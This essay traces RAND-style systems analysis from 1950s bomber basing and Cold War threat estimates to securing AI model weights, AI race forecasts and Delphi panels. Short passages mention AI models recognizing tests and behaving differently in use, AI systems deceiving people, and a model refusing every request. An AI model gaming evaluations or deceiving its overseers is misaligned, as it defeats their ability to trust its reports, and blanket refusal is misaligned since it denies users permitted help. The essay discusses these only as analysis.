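Refueling in the air was expensive because each extra stretch of range required more tankers. A B-47 force that refueled in the air to reach 5,200 nautical miles cost ten times as much as one that flew only as far as it could without refueling. A campaign to destroy 80 percent of a set of Soviet industrial targets would have cost 3.2 times as much with refueling in the air as with refueling on the ground. Adding an overseas refueling base raised the three-year cost of a bomber wing by only about 15 percent.

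Refueling bases were also poor targets. A bomber might spend only two or three hours at a base near Soviet territory, and at irregular times, so an attacker would probably find the base empty. Bombers in the United States needed enough warning to take off. The team estimated that 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers there if warning was inadequate, but less than 20 percent if it was adequate.

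Even within one system, the choice of measure could reverse the answer. Extra defenses at overseas bases would raise the cost of each bomber bought by 30 percent but lower the cost of each bomber that survived to fight by 35 percent. These figures imply that the defenses would roughly double the share of bombers surviving (1.30 ÷ 0.65 = 2), yet a budget officer comparing only the cost per bomber bought would have rejected them.

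The team then varied the attack from 30 bombs to 120. Refueling on the ground came out ahead even against the smaller attack, so the case for it did not rely on the alarm about Soviet strength that Wohlstetter later helped to spread. The best feature of the study is that its recommendation did not depend on how many bombs the Soviets would have in 1956, which nobody in Washington knew.

The final measure was still the cost of destroying targets in a war, and a force that is good at this may be bad at preventing one. In his lecture Wohlstetter admitted that RAND's reports tended to mention deterrence in the preface and then leave it out of the models. He illustrated the problem with two hypothetical forces. If the United States strikes first, a force based overseas destroys over three-quarters of Soviet cities, and one based at home destroys about half. If the Soviets strike first, they wipe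 out three-quarters of the overseas force, and what remains can do little damage, while the home force does not do much worse than before. The home force is therefore the better deterrent, although the overseas force would be better at winning a war that the Americans started. The basing team did not have to choose between these goals, as analysts usually do, because the system it recommended had both low losses on the ground and the greatest destructive power of the four.

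### What the Air Force did with it

RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) records that General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, had the study sped up in 1952. The team finished it in 1953 and briefed people throughout the Air Staff and at several commands. The Air Staff appointed a committee to examine the findings.

The team had to answer the argument that bombers based overseas could strike more often. *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location* (Wohlstetter and Rowen, 1952) considered the possibility that an overseas force could mount more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force based at home. Vandenberg gave such considerations great weight. The full study concluded that refueling on the ground was cheap enough for a home-based force to send every available bomber on every strike. The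 overseas force could not afford to do the same, so it would finish its campaign no sooner.

The study's effect is harder to judge. Hounshell thinks it probably influenced Air Force policy more than any other RAND systems study up to 1962. But Wohlstetter and colleagues noted that the Air Force was already moving toward the system they preferred, because Soviet nuclear weapons were multiplying. It had adopted refueling bases for some B-47 units, and most of the overseas sites it had planned would serve the new purpose. RAND therefore gave the study too much credit when it later claimed that the study had moved the country from a first-strike to a second-strike posture.

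Protection at home lagged behind. In its 1956 follow-up, RAND found large gaps in the warning system and judged SAC too slow to get its aircraft away even when warned. It recommended some fifty measures, which would cost about 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defense. By then missiles were also undermining the original solution. Wohlstetter and Hoffman had already concluded in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954) that the defenses recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against a missile that arrived with essentially no warning.

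### Protecting a file

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published a RAND report on a different asset, the weights of advanced AI models. Anyone who steals the weights gets the model without paying to train it.

The report covers 38 ways of gaining access to the weights, in nine categories, according to the summary in Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain*. A thief might run unauthorized code on a company's computers or use an employee's stolen password. The number of routes matters because the thief needs only one. If an attacker tried all 38, and each defense independently had a 98 percent chance of holding, the chance that at least one failed would be 1 − 0.98³⁸, or about 54 percent. Real attacks are not independent, and few attackers could try everything, but a company that blocks most routes well can still lose its model through a neglected one.

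Attackers also differ in skill and money. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes a range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations. The report judges how feasible each route would be for each kind of attacker, then defines five security levels to match:

- **Level 1** should stop amateurs.
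- **Level 2** should stop professionals looking for easy targets.
- **Level 3** should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.
- **Level 4** should stop routine operations by the most capable states.
- **Level 5** should stop those states even when the theft is one of their top priorities.

This is close to Wohlstetter's advice to look for the enemy capability at which a defense breaks down. In both studies the analysts know what they are protecting, whether a bomber on a runway or a file on a server. They can describe attackers by their capabilities and compare defenses by the strongest attacker each would stop, without knowing what Soviet or Chinese leaders want.

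Wohlstetter's team named a best system, while the study of AI model security leaves readers to choose among its security levels. When RAND later extended the approach to algorithmic insights, the research knowledge behind a model, it called the new framework "intentionally descriptive rather than prescriptive". A company can use such a framework to learn what it would take to stop a given attacker, but has to decide for itself which attackers it must stop.

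Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's security levels as a reference and recommended higher levels for models with more dangerous abilities. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI instead leaves developers to define their own security goal, provided that it covers insiders and non-state outside attackers. In its work on algorithmic insights, RAND observed that the measures at the lower levels resemble good industry practice, which most leading developers might already follow, so a company may reach one of those levels without changing much.

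Stronger security can also conflict with other aims. A company at the fifth level would shut out the spies on whom Mutual Assured AI Malfunction partly relies. That would be a success if theft were the only concern, but it might not be if there were also a risk of a panicky attack.

### McNamara's numbers

Systems analysis reached the top of the Pentagon in 1961, when Robert McNamara became secretary of defense. He brought in analysts from RAND, including Charles Hitch as comptroller and Alain Enthoven, who later ran systems analysis. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* reports that McNamara compared bombers with missiles by asking how many warheads each could deliver, how accurately, how well each could get through enemy defenses, and how much of each force would survive a first strike. He defined cost-effectiveness as "combat effectiveness per dollar of outlay". People could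 dispute his figures, but the method suited the question, which resembled the earlier one about bomber bases.

Systems analysis suited the war in Vietnam much less well. The war had no front line, so American commanders reported progress partly by counting enemy dead. Officers whose careers depended on the count had a reason to inflate it, and units sometimes counted dead civilians as fighters. Even an accurate count would have been misleading, because North Vietnam could replace its losses. In 1967 Enthoven's own office argued that the communist forces started most of the fighting and could therefore keep their casualties to a level they could sustain.

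People therefore used the body count without the rest of systems analysis. Nobody who relied on it had compared it with other measures or asked what the enemy would do in response. Nearly a decade earlier, Wohlstetter had used traffic police to explain this danger in his lecture. Officers catch the most speeders by hiding, but they prevent the most speeding when drivers can see them. Similarly, soldiers who keep insurgents away from a village may have few bodies to report.

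A similar case arose late in the Second World War. According to American Heritage, many American officers still measured success by damage to German industry and wanted to bomb the coal mines of the Ruhr. Civilian advisers pointed out that Germany was nearly beaten and that the mines would soon be worth protecting.

In *A Litany of Horrors*, Johnson thinks the real fault of RAND's analysts was that they rarely studied how actual societies worked, not that they cared only about what they could count, as critics often say. He considers RAND's conclusions on counterinsurgency during the Vietnam War badly wrong. His criticism explains why RAND could still do well on bomber bases. That work used facts such as the range of a B-47, which analysts could establish without understanding Russia. Working out what would make Vietnamese farmers support the government required knowing a good deal about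 them.

Some questions about AI resemble the bomber-base problem. A company with a fixed security budget can ask how to divide it among defenses against the 38 attack routes. A government can compare the cost of hardening a data center with that of building a second one elsewhere, or estimate how many inspectors it would need to find a hidden cluster of chips of a given size. In each case, an analyst can list the options and test them against weaker and stronger opponents.

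Measuring the safety of a model's behavior is more like measuring progress in the Vietnam War. A developer might track the share of harmful requests that its model refuses. A model that refused every request would score perfectly but be useless, like the bombers under the Antarctic ice. A model that had learned to recognize tests could also score well and then behave differently in use, adapting to the measure as North Vietnam did.

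Systems analysis is weakest on the largest choices. A company can use RAND's security levels to work out what it would need to keep a state from stealing its model. The decision whether to delay the model until that protection is in place depends on how much harm a thief could do with it and what rivals would do in the meantime, which are the payoffs that nobody could measure in the race models.

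## Estimating the rival: the bomber gap, the missile gap, Team B and the AI race

The advice in RAND's bomber-base study was the same whether the Soviets attacked with 30 bombs or 120. Most decisions about a rival depend more on estimating it correctly. In the race models, a government that is certain its rival will race usually does better to race as well, so a mistaken prediction that the rival will race can cause a race. American officials overestimated the Soviet Union several times during the Cold War. This is usually called threat inflation, which means estimating a rival's strength or intentions well above what the evidence supports.

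### Twenty-eight bombers over Moscow

On July 13, 1955, American air attachés watched the Soviet Aviation Day display in Moscow. Ten Bisons, a new type of bomber that might be able to reach the United States, flew past, followed by two groups of nine. Having counted 28 Bisons, Air Force intelligence reasoned that the Soviets had probably built about twice that many. In the 1956 National Intelligence Estimate, a joint forecast, the American intelligence agencies said that the Soviets could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. At one point the Air Force predicted 600 to 800 Bisons.

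The journalist Fred Kaplan explains the arithmetic behind the bomber forecast in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection. One factory in Moscow made all the Bison bombers, and analysts worked out its floor space from German wartime photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts and would speed up with practice, as American factories did, and that the Soviets would build a second one. They also believed that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to destroy the long list of American targets they wanted to hit. A forecast of 500 therefore seemed right to them, and they discounted evidence for a smaller number.

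Economists at the CIA, led by Edward Proctor, found the mistake by studying the numbers on the aircraft's tails. These ended in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 or 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The Air Force's forecast depended on the factory building Bisons in batches of ten, but the tail numbers suggested batches of five. The Air Force replied that the CIA had seen too few aircraft to be sure. If the batches had been of ten, about half the tails would have had numbers in the missing ranges. The chance of seeing none of these would have been one in eight after three sightings, but about one in a thousand after ten.

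The Air Force had its reputation to protect, and a large Soviet bomber fleet was also its best argument for a large American one. Army intelligence, whose service competed for the same money, sided with the CIA. The dispute ended only after the Soviets tested a long-range missile and launched Sputnik in 1957, when the estimators dropped the high bomber forecasts. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* puts the 1955 forecast at nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960. According to a declassified estimate posted by The Black Vault, the Soviet Union had 195 heavy bombers and tankers in October 1972.

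### From 500 bombers to 500 missiles

In November 1957 the agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash program. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. Kaplan thinks Air Force intelligence had kept the number 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". Bird and Bird, both former CIA analysts, call the missile estimates reasonable but wrong.

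That same month President Eisenhower received the Gaither report from a committee of outside experts he had appointed. The committee's first chairman, Rowan Gaither, also sat on RAND's board. The committee warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground, and called for more missiles, better-protected bombers and fallout shelters. Its members did not know that the missile forecast had replaced a failed bomber forecast. Eisenhower learned this later, when he had an aide go through the old estimates, and it made him more confident in resisting the alarm.

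The table shows the number of Soviet ICBM launchers that the agencies forecast in a February 1960 estimate and the number that American analysts later found.

| Middle of | Actual | Air Force forecast | Main forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

By the summer of 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of America's Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the true number was much higher. The CIA's director, Allen Dulles, ordered an investigation, which found nothing to support the claim. In Convair's experience a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready, so six tests were too few for the Soviets to have 500 missiles ready as forecast. Lanphier thought the CIA had missed tests, but over the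 next several months Dulles and his staff reluctantly concluded that the forecast was wrong.

Dulles's analysts also began to estimate what the Soviets would probably build, rather than the most they could build. This was an improvement, but the administration's critics suspected a trick. At a Senate hearing in January 1960, Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed. Eisenhower could have answered some of the critics by telling them about the U-2, a spy plane that had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, but he kept it secret from Congress.

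The U-2 never photographed enough territory to show that the suspected missiles were not there. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite brought back more usable photographs than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles were a bluff. As satellite coverage grew, one suspected missile site after another turned out to be empty or barely begun.

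The agencies issued a new estimate on September 21, 1961, which the U.S. State Department has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now thought the Soviets had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers, though the Air Force dissented and said about 50. Even 10 was more than twice the true number. But with better evidence they forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

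Several parties had gained from the belief in a missile gap. The Air Force and Convair wanted large missile programs, the Democrats had an issue for the 1960 election, and Khrushchev enjoyed the prestige of a force he did not have. The United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once, and by 1961 it was ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles.

RAND's strategists were less well informed than they thought. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending contractors the national estimates, so RAND received only the Air Force's higher figures. When its analysts varied their assumptions, as systems analysis requires, they tried Soviet attacks with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500 and thought this was more than reasonable. They did not know that some agencies expected only 50. Wohlstetter had written that the number of missiles mattered less than whether American forces could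 survive an attack. But his warning was urgent only if the Soviets would soon have enough missiles to destroy the bomber bases. By the lowest estimates, that danger would not have come until 1963, when the United States would have missiles in submarines.

### Team B and the missing weapon

By the 1970s the Soviet Union had built the force that analysts had once imagined. The declassified estimate for October 1972 gives it 1,527 ICBM launchers, against 1,054 American ones. The argument was now about what the missiles were for. In 1976 the CIA let a group of outsiders examine its secret evidence on Soviet aims and write a competing assessment. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the group, which became known as Team B.

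Team B's report, which the CIA released as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), describes the Soviet government as preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. The team pointed to Soviet air defenses, civil defense and the growing ability of Soviet missiles to destroy American weapons. In the text published by the U.S. State Department, the team wrote that Soviet leaders saw decisive superiority as "practical and attainable in a programmed fashion".

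Team B's most criticized reasoning was about detecting submarines. The Soviets had long worked on ways to find submarines without listening for them, but American intelligence had seen no such system in service. Team B found the absence hard to understand and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one without anyone noticing.

A small calculation shows the error in this reasoning. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a secret weapon exists, and an 80 percent chance that the Soviets could hide it completely if it does. If the analyst looks and finds nothing, the chance that it exists should fall to about 17 percent (0.16 ÷ 0.96). Better concealment would make the fall smaller, but could never make the chance rise. Silence is evidence of a secret only when we would expect to hear something if there were no secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov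 noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb, but Team B had no such change to point to.

Satellite photographs could not show what Soviet leaders wanted, so Team B's claims took years to test. The team expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they built roughly half that many. It also judged that the Soviet economy's problems were "serious but, on the plane of international competition, not debilitating," but the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. In the meantime, Team B's conclusions helped the opponents of détente, the policy of easing tension with Moscow, and Pipes joined President Reagan's National Security Council staff.

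Team B did better on Soviet thinking. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with showing the CIA the danger of mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival thinks as you do. In *Knowing Your Enemy*, Balzer (2024) cites evidence that the Kremlin considered itself in a "struggle for strategic superiority" after the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union spent 1 to 2 percent of its output on underground command centers, which is hard to explain if its leaders had accepted that nobody could survive a nuclear war. But Balzer also quotes a senior Russian official who attributed the missile build-up to "a kind of internal arms race" within the Soviet defense industry, which fits poorly with the orderly pursuit of victory that Team B described.

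The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* is a fair assessment of the Team B exercise. The committee approved of asking outsiders to review the estimates and thought some of their criticisms were valid, especially on technical questions. But the organizers chose a team that represented only one segment of opinion. The team also spent much of its time attacking old estimates instead of producing new ones, which made it harder to hold to account.

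### Why the errors usually ran high

Balzer, who also wrote the Strategy Bridge article, blames mirror-imaging for the bomber and missile gaps. Americans feared another Pearl Harbor and had a strong tradition of long-range bombing, so they expected the Soviets to want a large force that could strike across oceans. Soviet leaders remembered the German invasion of 1941 and worried more about Europe. Until 1960 their missiles belonged to the Ground Forces, which had little interest in hitting America. The September 1961 estimate supports this explanation. The Soviets had hardly any ICBMs but an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe.

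Mirror-imaging cannot explain why the American agencies disagreed with one another. In August 1960 the Air Force expected the Soviets to have 700 ICBMs by mid-1963, the CIA expected 400, and the Army and Navy expected 200. The agencies had much the same evidence and the same national habits of mind, but different budgets to defend. The Army and Navy came closest, though they too had an interest in their estimate, because a small Soviet missile force weakened the Air Force's claim on money. Officials at the CIA and in the Air Force dismissed the Army and Navy figures partly for that reason, and partly because the head of naval intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. An estimator's motives are a good reason to check a figure, but they do not show that it is wrong.

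Secrecy made all this worse because analysts had few facts and filled the gaps with what they already believed about Soviet aims. George Keegan, an intelligence officer at the Strategic Air Command, gave briefings on Soviet missiles supposedly hidden in barns and medieval monasteries, a claim that photographs of empty fields could not have refuted.

The same habits can also make an estimate too low. In 1965 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said the Soviets had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were "not seeking to engage us in that contest." He thought more missiles were a waste of money and assumed Soviet leaders would agree. By 1975, Balzer reports, the Soviets had 1,572 ICBMs and 815 missiles on submarines. James Schlesinger, a RAND economist who later became defense secretary, complained in 1968 that Americans had swung from seeing the Soviets as brutes who understood only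 force to seeing them as partners just like themselves.

Balzer takes McNamara's error as evidence that American restraint did not influence the Soviets. McNamara thought the Soviets were reacting to the earlier American build-up. If he was even partly right, the mistaken belief in a missile gap in 1960 contributed to the force the Soviets had built by 1970.

### How far behind is China?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on superintelligence. He thought that AGI was plausible by 2027 and that a lead of even a few months could then decide who held military power. He thought China could catch up by building power plants and data centers faster and by stealing American methods. He called for much tighter security at AI companies and expected the US government to take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028.

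Believers in the missile gap said that the Soviet Union was ahead. Aschenbrenner instead described what China could do if its leaders committed to superintelligence, and he urged Americans to plan on the assumption that they would. Readers could easily mistake this for evidence that China's leaders had already committed. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" As of December 2026, private companies still ran the leading American projects.

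In a critique whose title calls the AI race "the most dangerous fiction," the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese dash for superintelligence, and that talk of a race could provoke one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also find that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." They oppose a race for other reasons too, so they have a position to defend, as do AI companies that cite China when arguing against regulation.

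The quality of Chinese AI models is much easier to check than the quality of Soviet missiles was. In the 1950s no American had seen a Soviet ICBM, and CIA scientists had to infer its size from radar and radio signals. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone with enough computers can run and test them.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured in days how far open-weight models, whose weights are public, trail proprietary ones. He took the score of each leading open-weight model and looked for the first proprietary model to have matched it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1, a proprietary American model, had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind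 the frontier.

Other measures give larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, judged by how long a task models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking skills. An earlier forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, estimated four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The lag may be smaller on public tests because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen.

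An official could use these figures to tell Congress that China is three months behind the United States, most of a year behind, or three months ahead in open-weight models, and each claim would have some support. Raschka's figure also depends on the date of measurement. Kimi trailed by 64 days when its weights came out on November 4 and by 93 days a month later, because no better open-weight model had come out in the meantime.

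The bigger uncertainty is about unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. Suppose an American company keeps a new model private for six months before releasing it, and a Chinese company does so for two. If the Chinese company's released models are three months behind, the company is really seven months behind. If the Chinese company is the more secretive one, its true lag could be close to zero. Computing power is also hard to estimate, because satellite photos can show a data center but not the chips inside or what they are being used for. And outsiders cannot tell from a good model whether its makers, or their government, want superintelligence, a profitable business or national prestige.

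A three-month gap could be decisive or trivial, depending on how quickly a lead in AI can grow, which is also the main dispute over Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. RAND's strategists also relied on a theory when they argued that even the low estimates of Soviet missiles were dangerous. The theory may have been right, but counting missiles could not confirm it.

### Checks for an estimator

An analyst who believes that China is racing to superintelligence could write down in advance what else should be true if it is. In 1960 the CIA estimated from American experience that 500 Soviet missiles would have required up to 500,000 construction workers, but there was no sign of them. A Chinese crash program would presumably need huge purchases of chips, new power supplies and the transfer of leading researchers to secret work. The analyst should also say how long these signs could be missing before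 they would lower the estimate, because otherwise any delay can be taken as proof of good concealment.

It also helps to keep separate figures for the most a rival could do, what it will probably do and what it has done. After a forecast fails, someone should re-examine the assumptions behind it. The failure of the bomber forecast should have cast doubt on the belief that the Soviets wanted 500 long-range weapons, but analysts kept that belief and applied it to missiles.

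Readers of estimates need to see the dissents. RAND's analysts would have drawn different conclusions from the full range of forecasts, in which the Army's and Navy's figures were the most useful. For AI, this could mean asking people who want more export controls, people who sell chips to China and people who want an international agreement to forecast the same gap on the same date. Team B's organizers could have added a team that thought the CIA was too alarmed. Each team should also have had to give numbers and dates, so that others could later check its accuracy.

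These checks would protect against the opposite mistake only if the analyst also applied them to reassuring claims. The belief that Beijing cares only about practical uses of AI could repeat McNamara's assumption that a rival has sensible priorities. Analysts who hold that belief should list the signs that would show it to be wrong.

### When the threat is AI itself

People who warn about dangerous AI can make the same errors. They may treat what a future system could do as a prediction of what it will do. AI safety organizations raise money by describing a serious danger, and a theory about AI systems seeking power depends on a capable opponent as much as Wohlstetter's did. AI companies have reasons both to overstate the danger and to understate it, since they profit from seeming powerful and from seeming safe.

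Team B's reasoning is especially tempting when judging AI systems. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behavior. Good behavior in a test is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. But it isn't evidence of hidden aims, and a researcher who treats it that way repeats Team B's mistake. However, researchers have caught AI systems deceiving people, whereas nobody had found the missing Soviet submarine detector.

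The danger could just as well be greater than most people think. Naval intelligence doubted the Soviet bomb partly because its chief could not believe that anyone else was clever enough to build one. Many people have been equally sure that machines would never do tasks they now do. Rendall and colleagues also worry that early success in controlling AI could make people complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have done.

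High stakes are a reason to act on a small risk, but not to exaggerate it. Suppose an analyst estimates that an AI system has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster a hundred times as harmful as delaying its release. An official who weighs both the probability and the harm would choose to delay, because the expected harm from release is five times the harm from waiting. If the analyst reports 20 percent to be on the safe side, the official will count the severity of the disaster twice and may accept a delay that does far more harm than it prevents. If the analyst reports zero to avoid sounding alarmist, the official will see no reason to wait.

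## Delphi and the forecasting of AI by expert panels

Intelligence agencies could not observe technologies that did not exist yet, so RAND had to rely on expert opinion for questions about the distant future. In the early 1950s, Olaf Helmer and his colleague Norman Dalkey devised a method for collecting it, which they called Delphi. They distrusted committees, where senior people can win arguments by rank and people are reluctant to back down in front of colleagues. In a Delphi study, the experts never meet. They answer questionnaires anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round. Researchers now use surveys and panels with some of the same features to estimate when AGI might arrive.

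### Four questionnaires

Helmer described the usual Delphi procedure in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967). It has four rounds, and experts whose answers are far from the rest have to defend or reconsider them. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) gives a good example from a panel on scientific breakthroughs.

In the first round, Gordon and Helmer asked the panel to list inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The replies produced 49 items, including chemical control over heredity. In the second round, each expert estimated how likely each item was to arrive in various periods. From these estimates, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert thought the item had an even chance of happening. They then noted the median, or middle answer, and the quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarters of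 the answers. For control over heredity, the median was 1993, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1982 to 2033.

In the third round Gordon and Helmer told the panel that most members expected this to happen but disagreed about when, and asked those with unusually early or late dates to explain. Some doubters replied that doctors would have to treat the embryo in the womb, where they could not reach it. Gordon and Helmer passed this argument on in the fourth round. They had also reworded the item to cover only "some" hereditary defects. The final median was 2000, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1990 to 2010.

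In 2000, almost exactly the year the panel had forecast, French doctors reported using gene therapy to treat children with a severe immune disorder. The doubters' argument failed because the doctors could alter the children's own bone marrow cells after birth.

### How many bombs?

In the first Delphi study, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. The original report was secret, so they did not publish an account of the study until about a decade later, in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the seven were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer.

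The experts' first answers ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2. The narrower range would be more useful to an Air Force planner, provided it was right.

Nobody could check whether the experts' narrower range of estimates was more accurate. If the true number was 1,000, their first range contained it and their last did not. The experts may have converged because they learned from one another's reasons, or because each saw where the middle was and moved toward it, and either would produce the same narrow range.

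### The future as seen in 1964

Gordon and Helmer's study was much larger. They approached about 150 people and got replies from 82, of whom 42 were RAND employees or consultants. Six panels considered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Each panel returned an average of 14.5 questionnaires per round, so a quarter of a panel was three or four people.

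Many of the forecasts had dates, so readers can now check them.

| Event | Median forecast | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | In place by 1969 |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | No fusion power station yet |
| A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | 1984–2000 | Nothing close by 2000 |
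| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not achieved |
| General immunization against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not achieved |
| Correction of some hereditary defects | 2000 | 1990–2010 | First successes around 2000 |

The middle half shows how much the experts disagreed, not how uncertain each of them was. To measure individual uncertainty, Gordon and Helmer asked three of the panels when they would be 90 percent confident that an event would have happened. On average, this date was 1.8 times as far away as the date for an even chance. At that ratio, the experts would have been 90 percent confident of fusion power by about 2004 and of the high-IQ machine by about 2011, so reading the median too literally does not fully explain these misses.

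The automation panel also expected that computers would take over enough office work by about 1980 to displace a quarter of the work force. Computers did transform offices, but without unemployment on that scale. The population panel's forecast was too low. It expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, and there were about 6.1 billion. Extrapolating growth of 2 percent a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have given about 6.4 billion, which is closer than the panel's forecast.

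RAND's own review is more favorable. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, writes that many of the predictions came true, citing artificial organs, oral contraception and automated translation. But the translation forecast should not get full credit, because Gordon and Helmer included automatic translating machines in their composite picture of 1984, and the machines came into everyday use decades later.

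The war panel put the chance of another major war within ten years at 10 percent. It attributed most of the danger to the escalation of a crisis or a small war, and only 7 percent of it to a surprise attack with no crisis beforehand. This was close to Brodie's view, but much of RAND's work on bomber bases had been driven by fear of a surprise attack. No such war occurred, but a single outcome cannot show whether 10 percent was a good estimate.

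### Agreement and accuracy

Delphi spread quickly. In 1971 the CIA's *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* applied it to a difficult intelligence question. Sackman (1974), a RAND researcher, judged the method "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated" in *Delphi Assessment*. He thought properly designed questionnaires and experiments should replace it, except perhaps where it served as an informal aid to thinking.

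Sackman complained that Delphi questionnaires did not meet ordinary standards of test design. Organizers had no consistent definition of an expert, and the answers of experts and laymen were often indistinguishable. He also thought the feedback pushed people toward agreement, which readers then mistook for accuracy.

The 1964 study supports him on several of these points. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous and that many respondents were not expert on every question they answered. They thought feedback exerted an "anonymous social pressure", though a milder one than the pressure in a meeting. When they asked a question twice, the range of the middle half of the answers typically shrank to five-eighths of its original width. But they had dropped some questions on which the panel was badly divided, so this figure probably overstates how readily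 experts agree.

Gordon and Helmer's question about machine intelligence shows how agreement can mislead. An early version asked when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least about a quarter of the panel answered "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced this with the IQ test question. The median answer was then 1995, with the middle half of the answers between 1985 and 2025. After they explained that "comprehends" meant only responding to printed questions in English, perhaps with diagrams, the median moved to 1990 and the range shrank to 1984–2000. Much of the apparent convergence came from asking about an easier event. The last round also made the forecast worse, since machines that could read and answer such a test arrived in the 2020s, within the earlier range but well outside the later one.

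Gordon and Helmer had anticipated much of Sackman's criticism. They replied that people who plan decades ahead will rely on intuition anyway, and that the same faults are usually worse when they do so informally. Khodyakov (2023) defends Delphi on similar grounds, as a substitute for evidence where none exists. This is a good reason to prefer Delphi to a committee, but a one-round poll is also anonymous and much cheaper, so the later rounds are worthwhile only if they improve on the first.

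Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that Delphi panels usually became more accurate from round to round on questions where RAND could check the answers. Someone already knew the answers to those questions or soon would, so the result may not hold for events thirty years away. Dalkey also found that most of the convergence came between the first and second rounds. The experiments therefore support holding a second round, but they give much less support to the customs of holding four and of treating a narrow range of answers as a sign of success.

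### Panels on AI

Researchers have used three main methods to ask experts when AI will reach some level of ability. The simplest is a large survey. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Each answered once, without seeing the others' answers.

Forecasting tournaments let participants revise their predictions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran one on threats to humanity with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. Participants exchanged arguments to try to persuade one another. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 superforecasters and experts to find out what drove their disagreements about AI. This focus on disagreement is a useful departure from Delphi, because a policymaker may learn more from why two informed people disagree than from the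 midpoint between their forecasts.

The third way is a standing panel, such as the one the institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its first three surveys. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and together wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation. Panelists can revise their views when the institute repeats a question months later. By then they have seen both new events and other people's reasons, so it is unclear from a revision alone which of the two caused it.

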